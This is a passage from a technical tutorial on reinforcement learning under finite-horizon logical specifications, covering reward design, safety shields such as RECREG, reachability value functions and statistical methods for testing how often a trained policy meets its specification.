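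*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents that search for information over several turns. Runs that reach the interaction limit get the environment's reward, while runs that the trainer stops early to save computing time get an estimated value. Of the reward designs tested, giving all the early-stopped runs zero produced the lowest average accuracy.

A trainer can also discourage long runs before they reach the cap. *DAPO* uses a length penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. But under the specification, all correct answers within the cap are equally good, and a strong penalty can reduce the number of successes. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) tested a penalty for each action in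 an image-search task. A penalty of 0.02 shortened runs while accuracy stayed comparable, but a penalty of 0.05 reduced accuracy.

### When almost every run fails

A reward of 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise is correct, but an untrained agent may never earn the 1. For example, a robot that moves left or right with equal probability in a long corridor is unlikely to reach a distant dock if its deadline, in steps, is only twice the distance to the dock.

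| Distance to the dock | H | Chance of success | Average training steps before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 38 | About 750 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 in 690 | About 28,000 |
| 40 | 80 | 1 in 177,000 | About 14 million |

Success becomes rarer when the task needs more correct decisions. If only one of five actions is right at each of 20 steps, a random policy succeeds about once in 95 trillion runs. A longer deadline alone does not have this effect, and with the dock still 20 squares away, raising H from 40 to 400 increases the chance of success from 0.15% to 32%.

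One remedy, hindsight experience replay, is to relabel failed runs with goals they did reach. If a robot sets out for the dock but ends up at the printer, its run is relabelled as a successful run for "reach the printer". This requires a policy that takes the goal as an input.

Relabelling runs with the goals they reached can overstate a policy's success rate when outcomes are partly random. For example, a revolving door might release the robot on the left or the right with equal probability. If the trainer labels each run with the side the robot reached, going through the door appears to succeed every time for both goals, although it reaches a chosen side only half the time. Choosing the new goals independently of the outcome avoids this bias but produces fewer successes. Relabelling also cannot undo a safety violation, so a run that passes through an unsafe stairwell fails reach-avoid for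 every target it reaches afterwards.

Another remedy is to shape the reward by also rewarding progress. Suppose the robot starts 20 squares from the dock, gains 0.05 for each square it moves closer and loses 0.05 for each square it moves away. Policy A docks with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends where it began. With 1 for docking and 1 for progress, its average total is 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. Policy B always stops one square short and totals 0.95, so it scores higher than Policy A even though it never docks.

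The trainer can prevent this by subtracting the net bonus at the end of every run, including successful ones. With γ = 1, A then earns 0.4 on average and B earns 0, which are their satisfaction probabilities. The bonuses still give the robot feedback on each move. The final subtraction is essential when the task has a real deadline, because otherwise the robot keeps whatever progress bonus it has at step H.

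A curriculum starts with an easier version of the task. For safety, shortening the horizon H is enough to make the task easier. For reachability, a shorter H makes success harder, so the trainer should also start the robot closer to the target. If the network's time input counts the steps left, training with H = 20 teaches it what to do in the last 20 steps of a longer task. If the input counts the steps taken, the network applies what it learned at the wrong times when H changes, because the same count then leaves a different number of steps.

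*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used a curriculum over answer length. The 8K stage lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6, as answers shrank from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000. But after the 16K stage the score reached 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a model that skipped the 8K stage. Extending the 8K stage from 1,200 to 2,300 training steps gave no added benefit. A temporary drop in the score therefore doesn't prove that a curriculum has failed, though this evidence comes from one family of models.

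### Scores for near misses

Signal temporal logic (STL) provides a more systematic way to reward partial success, using a score that Manganaris and colleagues call "robustness". For a basic condition such as "at least 0.3 metres from the stairwell", the score is the distance in metres minus 0.3. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

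Suppose the robot must come within 0.5 metres of the dock by step 4 and stay at least 0.3 metres from the stairwell until then. The last column shows the lower of the dock score and the worst safety score from the earlier steps.

| Step | Distance to dock (m) | Dock score | Distance to stairwell (m) | Safety score | Score for arriving at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −2.5 |
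| 1 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The run scores 0.2, the highest value in the last column. If the robot had stopped at step 2, it would have scored −0.6, better than the −2.5 for never moving, whereas a yes-or-no reward gives 0 to both.

The score depends on the single worst moment, here the pass by the stairwell at step 2. Small improvements at other steps don't change it, so the learning signal can still be sparse. The agent also needs to remember the lowest safety score so far, because two runs in the same place may end with different scores. If one condition is measured in metres and another in percent of battery charge, the choice of units affects which one determines the score.

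As with Cart Pole's rewards, the policy with the higher average score can have the lower satisfaction probability:

| Policy | Successful runs | Failed runs | Satisfaction probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, each scoring 0.1 | 10%, each scoring −2 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| B | 50%, each scoring 0.4 | 50%, each scoring −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Policy A usually succeeds by a small margin but occasionally fails badly, while policy B either succeeds comfortably or fails narrowly. Limiting every score to between −0.1 and 0.1 gives A the higher average, 0.08 compared with 0 for B, but it also removes the difference between a near miss and a complete failure. A practical compromise is to train with the full score and then choose the trained policy that satisfies the specification in the most runs.

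### From SPECTRL to SpecRLBench

SPECTRL automated much of this work in 2019. It compiled a formula into an automaton with extra memory for scores and generated shaped rewards from those scores. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks such as steering a robot around an obstacle with limited fuel. But these tasks were short, and SPECTRL could not handle the longer ones in DiRL's tests.

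SpecRLBench provides more recent results. Guo and colleagues trained five methods for 15 million steps each, with a reward of 1 for reaching a required target and −1 for entering a forbidden one. Besides the Letter and Zone tasks, the benchmark has Arm tasks, in which a robot arm must move its gripper through coloured regions. The table gives success rates first on formulas like those in training, then on longer, unfamiliar ones. Each figure averages five training runs with 100 test episodes each.

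| Method | Letter | Zone | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

RAD-embeddings encodes the task's automaton for the policy. GenZ-LTL treats safety as a separate constraint, which kept its violation rate at 1% or below in these tests. Some of the people who built the benchmark also developed GenZ-LTL, so independent tests would be useful. GenZ-LTL was much less reliable on tasks that required foresight in the tests by Jackermeier and colleagues.

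The failures had different causes. On the unfamiliar Zone tasks, GCRL-LTL broke a safety rule in 11% of runs and ran out of time in another 26%. Even its successful runs averaged 726 of the 1,000 steps allowed, so it would probably succeed much less often with a shorter deadline. In separate tests in Letter, success rates fell for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL as the number of targets increased from 2 to 10. When the list of letters to avoid grew longer, violation rates rose for every method except GenZ-LTL, whose success rate still fell.

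More complex robots, camera images and moving regions also reduced success. Guo and colleagues then tested the policies, which had been trained with one robot, on tasks for several robots. When the robots had to reach regions together, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of runs and broke a rule in 1%, so almost all of its failures were timeouts.

The training objective may contribute to some of these results. In Letter, the methods used a discount factor of 0.94, so a reward at step 75 counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, although reaching the target at step 75 is still scored as a success. The benchmark measures how well discounted training carries over to a test with a step limit. Giving the policy a clock and training it with an undiscounted reward for success might give different results.

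### Diagnosing a failed training run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls once runs regularly reach the cap | Missing clock, or a training cut-off treated as an ending | Add the steps left to the input, and inspect the update target at the cap |
| The robot takes slow routes that miss a real deadline | The code bootstraps at step H | Confirm that an unfinished run has value 0 after step H |
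| The robot takes needless risks on a task without a deadline | The code counts a training cut-off as failure | Confirm that the code bootstraps from the true last state |
| Reward stays at zero | Random success is too rare | Count early successes, then start closer to the target |
| A language model stops learning and many answers hit the cap | Masking discards too many answers | Log the share of groups whose rewards differ, and try a higher cap |
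| Accuracy rises only on finished answers | Masking removes the incentive to finish | Count unfinished answers as failures |
| The average score rises but successes do not | The shaped reward or STL score favours other behaviour | Compare policies by the share of runs that satisfy the specification |
| Success falls on longer formulas | Unfamiliar tasks, slow routes or safety violations | Count late runs and unsafe runs separately |

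## Keeping an agent safe for a fixed number of steps

A robot penalized for entering a stairwell learns to avoid it only after some falls, and the penalty sets no limit on how often the trained robot falls. Designers who need such a limit often add a program that checks each action before the robot takes it. What the program should check depends on what the designer means by "safe".

### Three safety requirements

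| Requirement over H steps | Condition | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| No violation in any outcome | Every possible run satisfies G≤H ¬bad | Which transitions are possible |
| Limited probability of violation | P(F≤H bad) ≤ ε | How likely the transitions are |
| Limited expected cost | E[c1 + … + cH] ≤ d | How likely they are, and a cost for each step |

On the office floor, any move can slip, so a rule that allows no violations bans every move from a square next to a stairwell. A limit on the probability of a violation permits these moves as long as their combined risk stays below ε. A limit on expected cost defines a constrained MDP. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes constrained MDPs as the most common framework for safe reinforcement learning.

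A limit on expected cost does not imply a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose each step in the stairwell costs 1 and the budget is 1 per run. Policy A spends one step in the stairwell in every run. Its expected cost is 1, so it meets the budget even though it always violates the specification. Policy B stays out of the stairwell in 99% of runs and spends 200 steps there in the rest. It violates the specification in only 1% of runs, but its expected cost is 2, which exceeds the budget.

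The two requirements are equivalent if the cost is 1 for the first entry into a bad state and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then P(F≤H bad) and the designer can set d = ε. If a violating run costs at least 1 but may cost more, a budget d below 1 still keeps the probability of violation at or below d, though it is stricter than necessary. This bound can fail under discounting. With γ = 0.99, a first fall at step 500 costs about 0.007, so a robot that always falls at step 500 meets a budget of 0.01.

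### Looking ahead before each action

A shield is a program that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. It needs a recovery policy, such as braking or backing away, and a look-ahead of L steps. At each step:

1. The task policy, which the agent trains for reward, proposes an action a in state s.
2. The shield computes the probability of reaching a bad state within L steps if the agent takes a now and follows the recovery policy afterwards.
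3. If this probability is below a threshold, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it takes the recovery policy's action.

The probability in step 2 is

ρ_L(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · R_{L−1}(s′),

where R_k(s′) is the probability that the recovery policy, starting from s′, reaches a bad state within k steps. It is 1 if s′ is already bad. The backward recursion for reachability gives R_k if the recovery policy's action replaces the maximum over actions.

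The look-ahead has to be long enough to include the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a robot is moving at its top speed of five squares per step, and braking reduces its speed by one each step. Once it brakes, it takes five steps to stop and rolls 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 squares. The shield has to determine whether to let the robot drive one more step before braking.

| Squares to the stairwell | Covered in 3 steps | Three-step shield | Covered in 5 steps | Five-step shield |
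|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | Drive on | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 | Drive on |
| 15 | 12 | Drive on | 15 | Brake |
| 10 | 12 | Brake | — | Already braking |

The five-step shield brakes 15 squares from the stairwell, and the robot stops five squares before it. The three-step shield brakes at 10 squares and classifies this as safe, because three steps of braking cover only nine squares, but the robot enters the stairwell on the fourth braking step. A four-step look-ahead also fails, because it covers only 14 squares of travel when the stairwell is 15 away.

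### Dividing a total risk among the steps

With a threshold of 0.01 per action, the risk over a whole run can exceed 0.01, because the robot may take a thousand risky actions. By the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Limiting the risk to 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001 per step therefore keeps the total risk over 1,000 steps at or below 0.01.

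To apply this to a shield, sort the falls by the last task action before each of them. If the shield allowed a task action at step t, the chance of falling before the next task action is at most the risk it computed, which is below the threshold ε_t. This assumes that the look-ahead is long enough to catch all of the risk. Some falls may also happen before the first task action, while the recovery policy is in control. If R(s0) is the recovery policy's own risk from the start,

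P(violation) ≤ R(s0) + ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_999.

If a robot starts in a safe parking place and its recovery policy is to stay there, then R(s0) = 0. With thresholds of 0.00001, its total risk is at most 0.01.

Adding up the risks overestimates the total only slightly here. A thousand independent risks of 0.00001 give a total risk of 0.00995, and their sum is 0.01. The shield is too cautious because it divides the budget equally among the steps. Suppose the route to the dock passes one stairwell, with a risk of 0.005 on that step and none on any other. The total risk is half the budget, but the shield blocks the move because its risk is 500 times the per-step threshold.

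For runs that never end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest thresholds that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, such as ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). With ε = 0.01, this allows a risk of about 0.006 on the first action and 0.000000006 on the thousandth. So the robot could pass the stairwell on its first step but not on its second.

In practice, the agent keeps a running risk budget. After an action with immediate risk r, a budget b becomes (b − r)/(1 − r), which is the risk allowed over the remaining steps given that the agent survived the action. For example, if the agent starts with a budget of 0.01 and passing a stairwell carries a risk of about 0.005, about half the budget is left for later steps.

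With a running budget, the robot's total risk can still exceed the original budget. Suppose that budget is 0.01, and an action leads with equal probability to square A, where even the recovery policy falls with probability 0.018, or to square B, where it never falls. The average risk is 0.009, which is within the budget, so the shield allows the action. The budget stays at 0.01 because the action has no immediate risk. If the robot would use the full 0.01 after reaching B, its total risk is 0.5 × 0.018 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.014. An earlier method, ProbShield, avoids this by dividing the budget among the possible next states, but the agent then has to choose that division along with each action, which makes learning harder.

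### RECREG

RECREG is a shield for environments whose transition probabilities the agent may not know. It handles regular safety properties, which are safety specifications whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. Every LTL safety formula expresses such a property. For example, one property for the Atari game Seaquest requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG works on the product MDP, where violating the property means entering a bad state.

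The agent trains both policies at once. The recovery policy minimises the probability of ever reaching a bad state, and its training objective has no discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. When the shield blocks an action, the learner moves the task policy's value for that action towards 0, so the task policy stops proposing it. This works if rewards are never negative, as the convergence proof assumes. However, one of the test environments, Media Streaming, gives a reward of −1 for one of its two actions. Unless these rewards are shifted first, a blocked action can have a higher value than an allowed one.

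Three versions of RECREG obtain the risk in different ways. The exact version knows the transition probabilities. The model-based version estimates them from counts, then calculates or simulates the L-step risk. The model-free version learns the risk directly, with one table for each number of steps left:

Q_k(s, a) = E[1 if s′ is bad, otherwise Q_{k−1}(s′, recovery action)],

where Q_0 = 0 and s includes the automaton's state.

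RECREG looks only L steps ahead, but its guarantee covers the whole run. It therefore assumes that any action whose total risk reaches the threshold already reaches it within L steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and must soon collide. For a fixed recovery policy in a finite environment, such an L nearly always exists, because the risk within k steps approaches the total risk as k grows, but it is hard to know how large L must be. If the robot keeps pushing a jammed door that has a 0.000001 chance per push of opening onto a pit, the risk reaches 0.01 only after about 10,050 steps. Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a general learning guarantee for unbounded safety, and RECREG avoids this limit by assuming a suitable L.

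The paper suggests raising L, the number of steps, until the agent is safe enough, or setting it to the longest distance from the automaton's start state to its violation state. That distance can be far too short. For "never enter the stairwell", it is 1 even if the robot needs many steps to brake. The paper's tabular experiments used between 2 and 20 steps.

The main safety theorem states that the violation probability is at most ε if the recovery policy's risk from the start is below ε and the thresholds sum to at most ε. The proof has a gap because it applies the thresholds to every step before the last task action, including those taken by the recovery policy, which the shield doesn't check. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the robot starts where it falls with probability 0.009 even under the recovery policy. If it doesn't fall, it reaches safe ground and takes 999 task actions, each with a risk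 of 0.000009. Both conditions hold, but the total risk is about 0.018. The inequality in the previous section gives the correct limit of 2ε. A designer can restore the limit of ε by making the sum of the thresholds and the recovery policy's starting risk equal ε.

Another theorem covers the model-based version. It requires a number of visits to every state and action on the order of

(L/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

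where ε′ is an allowed estimation error smaller than the threshold. With L = 5, 100 states and ε′ = 0.00001, this is 25 trillion visits to each pair before the logarithm. The agent also has to make these visits before the guarantee applies. A third theorem says that all three versions eventually converge to the best task policy among those that the thresholds permit, without saying when.

Goodall and Belardinelli measured safety over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten training runs. The table shows the share of safe episodes in four of their settings. CPO is a constrained-MDP method.

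| Environment | Target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | CPO | Q-learning, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming: keep a data buffer from emptying | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.000 |
| Bridge Crossing: avoid lava on a slippery grid | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.368 |
| Colour Bomb V2: after a bomb square, reach a medical square within 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
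| Mini Pacman: collect food and avoid a ghost | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 | 0.973 | 0.396 |

The model-based and model-free versions each met the target in five of the nine settings. The appendix gives a lower target of 0.975 for the three Colour Bomb V2 settings, and by that standard the model-based version met the target in six settings and the model-free version in eight. CPO also came close to most targets, but it never reached the goal in Bridge Crossing.

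In Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, performance depended heavily on the risk estimate. The exact version earned 0.995 of a possible 1 and almost never met the ghost, so an agent can do well on both food and safety. The model-free version earned 0.912 but fell well short of the safety target. The model-based version came close to the target but earned only 0.063. It was also slower. It ran at about 250 steps per second when it calculated the risk and 27 when it simulated 10,000 runs for each decision, while the other two versions ran at 2,600.

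### Values that record the worst moment

Optimal control offers another quantity to check. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the worst safety margin along a run instead of a sum of costs. Let ℓ(s) be the danger in state s, such as the STL score for staying 0.3 metres from the stairwell with its sign reversed. It is positive when the robot is too close. With k steps left, the value is

V_k(s) = max{ℓ(s), min over a of V_{k−1}(s′)}, with V_0(s) = ℓ(s).

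If V_H(s0) is positive, the robot can't avoid a violation within H steps. If it is negative, its absolute value is the robot's distance from a violation at the closest moment. Standard solvers store these values on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers have tried to learn the values instead.

Without the step count, the equation no longer determines the value. Suppose a robot circles forever at a constant danger of −1. The correct value is −1, but V = 5 also satisfies V = max{−1, V}, so a learner that starts with a false alarm may never correct it. The usual remedy is discounting. An earlier method by Fisac and others uses

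V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}.

This has a single solution, but it mixes present danger with future danger and can change the sign. The table shows a robot that can no longer stop, with γ = 0.9.

| Steps before the fall | Danger now | True worst danger | Earlier discounting | Sign-preserving discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
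| 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The earlier method rates the robot as safe three steps before the fall. The last column multiplies each future danger by γ for every step of delay, which can't change the danger's sign. In discrete steps, the equation for this discounted value is V(s) = max{ℓ(s), γV(s′)}.

This kind of discounting already existed for Hamilton–Jacobi equations, but without a matching update rule for reinforcement learning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) supplies one and proves that applying it repeatedly leads to exactly the same value. The results cover finite and infinite horizons for deterministic, continuous-time systems whose equations of motion do not change over time. In numerical experiments, the computed values agreed closely with Hamilton–Jacobi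 solutions, including on the boundary where the value changes sign.

Discounting preserves the sign of the value but moves it closer to 0. If the danger stays at −0.5 for 500 steps and γ = 0.99, the value at the start is about −0.003, so a small error in a learned value can change whether the run is classified as safe. Over an infinite horizon, every run that stays safe has a value of exactly 0, whereas a fixed horizon keeps at least some gap between the values of safe and unsafe runs.

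λ-Reachability, the method behind the fall predictor of Chen and colleagues, changes how far each update looks ahead. It draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), and takes the highest danger in the next n states of a recorded run. It also includes the current estimate for the state after them, but only with probability δⁿ. With λ = 0.99, one update looks about 100 steps ahead on average, so news of a fall doesn't have to travel back one step at a time.

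In Fisac's version, γ has to be below 1 for learning to be stable and close to 1 for the values to be accurate. λ-Reachability uses a separate parameter for each requirement. Any δ below 1 makes the updates converge, and the solution approaches the true worst danger as λ approaches 1. With λ = δ = 0.99, each round of exact updates at least halves the largest error, whereas one-step discounting with γ = 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1%. The proof also shows that for λ below 1, the solution is never higher than the true worst danger, so any error makes a state look safer than it is.

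Neither value is a probability of violation. As with STL scores, the average can look safe even when some runs fail, so a designer who must limit the probability of violation still needs an estimate like the one in RECREG.

### Proofs and tests with neural networks

The proofs for RECREG and λ-Reachability cover exact values or tables of estimates that converge to them. When a neural network estimates the values instead, the proofs apply only if the network is accurate enough, and the evidence for its accuracy comes from tests.

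For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains policies inside it. The shield simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps and blocks an action if more than 1% of them contain a violation. With 512 futures, the smallest nonzero risk it can estimate is about 0.002, so it can't enforce a limit of 0.00001. The threshold of 0.01 applies at every step of episodes of at least 1,000 steps, so the thresholds sum to at least 10 and the safety theorem gives no limit.

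Violations still fell in tests. Under the 30-step surfacing rule in Seaquest, the violation rate fell from 17.9 per 10,000 without a constraint to 2.5, and the average score was no lower. An expected-cost method lowered it to 1.9 but scored less than a quarter as much. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks, RECREG cut the violation rate on one task from 5.6% to 0.5% and reduced the return from 22.2 to 17.3. On a harder task, it cut the rate from 18.8% to 2.1%, but the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9.

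Chen and colleagues tested λ-Reachability on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with 37 joints in simulation and 29 on the physical robot. They pushed the robot off balance or threw balls at it. "Warning time" is the share of the time before a violation for which the network had already raised an alarm. "Missed" is the share of states leading to a violation that the network classified as safe. The comparison method is Fisac's one-step discounting.

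| Task | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, one-step | Missed, λ-Reachability | Missed, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Physical robot, flat ground | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Physical robot, thrown balls | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

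The improvement over one-step updates is large, but on the physical robot the network still missed between a fifth and a third of the states that led to a violation, partly because of the move from simulation to noisy sensors. On flat ground, a shorter average look-ahead of two steps did slightly better on the physical robot but much worse in simulation. The method only evaluates a given policy, so a designer would have to add a shield or a recovery policy to prevent the falls it predicts.

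A safety proof can still hold for an agent that uses neural networks if the safety check does not rely on their accuracy. In PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, neural networks supply both the task actions and the recovery policy. The check simulates the recovery policy on known equations of motion to see whether it still reaches the certified resting region, where a simple linear controller takes over. A poorly trained recovery network therefore reduces the area in which the agent may operate but doesn't make the agent unsafe.

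A short look-ahead has the same effect. If the three-step shield in the braking example also required the robot to be at rest after three steps, it would limit the robot to two squares per step instead of letting it roll into the stairwell.

When the check fails, PS2-RL replaces the proposed action with the closest one that passes, rather than switching to the recovery action. It trains the task network through this correction so that the network learns to work within the limits. Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on keeping a wheeled vehicle in its lane and on flying a quadrotor with ten state variables through a loop. PS2-RL stayed safe in every run and performed better than all the other methods in the comparison.

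The program checks the recovery path only at selected moments. The proof also covers the time between them only if the dynamics are smooth and the control rate is high enough. Under these conditions, the theorem shows that if training finds the optimum, the task policy is the best of those that this recovery policy can certify. A better recovery policy might allow a higher reward with the same safety.

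## Checking whether a trained policy meets the specification

The designer has to measure how often a trained policy satisfies its specification, because training rewards and average scores don't show this. A fixed horizon makes the measurement simple, because every run has either satisfied or violated the specification by step H. The share of independent runs that satisfy the specification is an unbiased estimate of the satisfaction probability. Estimating this probability from simulated runs is called statistical model checking.

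Without a deadline, a tester may want to stop a run before it is clear whether the run meets the specification. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain that the tester can end such a run only by showing that it has entered a group of states that it cannot leave and that contains no target. This requires extra knowledge, such as a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

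### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy, including any shield and any randomness in its choice of actions. Freeze the specification too, including H and the labelling function.
2. Fix the distribution of starting states, and draw each start from it independently.
3. Choose the confidence level and the number of runs.
4. Run the policy until the verdict is settled, which takes at most H steps. Count every run, including those in which the software crashes.
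5. Report the number of runs, the number of successes and an interval for the satisfaction probability. For reach-avoid, report late runs and unsafe runs separately.

### How many runs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that works for any satisfaction probability. To be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the required number of runs is ln(40)/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445. This number doesn't depend on the horizon H or the number of states, although each run takes longer when the horizon is longer.

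Showing that failures are rare takes fewer runs if no run fails. A policy that fails with probability 0.001 has a 0.999^n chance of completing n runs without a failure. This chance first drops below 0.05 at n = 2,995.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability within 0.1 | Hoeffding | 185 |
| Within 0.01 | Hoeffding | 18,445 |
| Within 0.01 | Exact interval, worst case | 9,701 |
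| Failure probability below 1% | No failures | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | No failures | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | No failures | 29,956 |

On a physical robot that takes half a second per step, 2,995 runs of 200 steps last 83 hours, not counting resets.

The zero-failure test is also hard to pass. A policy that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy must fail less than once in about 28,000 runs. A tester who expects an occasional failure can instead plan about 4,740 runs and allow at most one failure, which supports the same claim.

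The tester has to choose the number of runs before testing starts. Suppose the tester plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 runs. The extension gives the policy a second chance to pass, so a policy that fails with probability exactly 0.001 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Exact intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact binomial interval, starts at the success probability for which the observed number of successes or more would occur with probability δ/2. It ends at the success probability for which that number or fewer would occur with probability δ/2. If 950 of 1,000 runs succeed, the 95% interval runs from 0.935 to 0.963, while Hoeffding's runs from 0.907 to 0.993. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside Hoeffding's.

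The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be badly wrong for probabilities near 0 or 1. After ten successes in ten runs, it has zero width and puts the satisfaction probability at exactly 1. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a better approximation, the Wilson interval, which gives 0.72 to 1 for the same runs, while the exact interval gives 0.69 to 1. Budde and colleagues classify both approximations as unsound because they reach 95% coverage only on average over all possible probabilities, and fall below it for some. They recommend the exact interval, and found that five of eight tools used a sound method by default when the user sets the number of runs.

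### Stopping early

Only two of ten tools used a sound method by default when the user sets the precision and the tool decides when to stop. Many compute a confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with exact intervals, because the width depends on how many runs have succeeded so far, and the tool tends to stop when those results happen to give a narrow interval.

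A sound alternative is to run the test in two stages. For example, if 1,000 pilot runs contain 20 failures, a 99% interval puts the failure probability below about 3.5% and uses 1% of the allowed 5% error. With a failure probability that low, about 1,500 further runs are enough to estimate it to within 0.01, using the remaining 4%. The total of 2,500 runs is about a quarter of the 9,701 that the exact interval needs in the worst case.

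If the owner only needs to know whether the satisfaction probability is above some threshold, the sequential probability ratio test can save more runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the owner would accept either verdict if the true probability is between 0.88 and 0.92. The tester keeps a running total that starts at 0. Each success adds ln(0.92/0.88), about 0.044, and each failure subtracts ln(0.12/0.08), about 0.405. The policy passes when the total reaches ln(19), about 2.94, and fails at −2.94, which keeps both error rates near 5%. A policy with no failures passes after 67 runs. The test takes about 75 runs on average if the true probability is 0.99, but about 500 if it is exactly 0.9. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 600 whatever the true probability is.

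Savings like these matter most on physical robots. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report a typical budget of 10 to 60 trials. Their sequential test, which compares two policies on success or failure, needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. If the evidence is still weak when the trials run out, the test ends without a winner. For comparisons with a fixed number of trials, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs of trials can distinguish policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

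### Rare failures

Plain simulation becomes impractical when a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs. Suppose the robot falls into the stairwell only if its wheels slip on five moves in a row, each with probability 0.1. The probability of a fall is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain none. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated probability to account for this.

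The tester raises the chance of a slip on those moves to 0.5. Now one run in 32 ends in a fall, so 10,000 runs contain about 312. Each fall counts for (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032 instead of 1, because the altered simulator produces it 3,125 times as often as the original. The estimate is 312 × 0.00032 / 10,000, or about 0.00001, with a standard error of about 6% of its value. Plain simulation would need about 32 million runs for the same precision.

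In a real system, the tester doesn't know which disturbances cause failures. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer train a neural network to choose disturbances based on the current state. They tested it on four simulated systems with horizons of 20 to 200 steps. In one, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright for 20 steps, and fails about twice in 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, the estimate from plain simulation was off by 81% on average and theirs by 6%. The reference value came from 10 million plain runs, which would contain only about 196 failures, so it has a standard error of about 7%, far smaller than the gap between the two methods.

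Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure. An older method in the same comparison found only failures in which the pendulum fell to one side, and its estimate was 54% too low.

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged. The tester defines stages on the way to a failure, such as coming within three squares of the stairwell, then two, then one. Runs that reach a stage become starting points for new runs, and the failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that get from each stage to the next. If there are four stages and one run in 20 gets through each, the result is 1 in 160,000. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state that includes the number of steps left. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of stages.

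### Exact checks and certificates

| Check | What it needs | What it gives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
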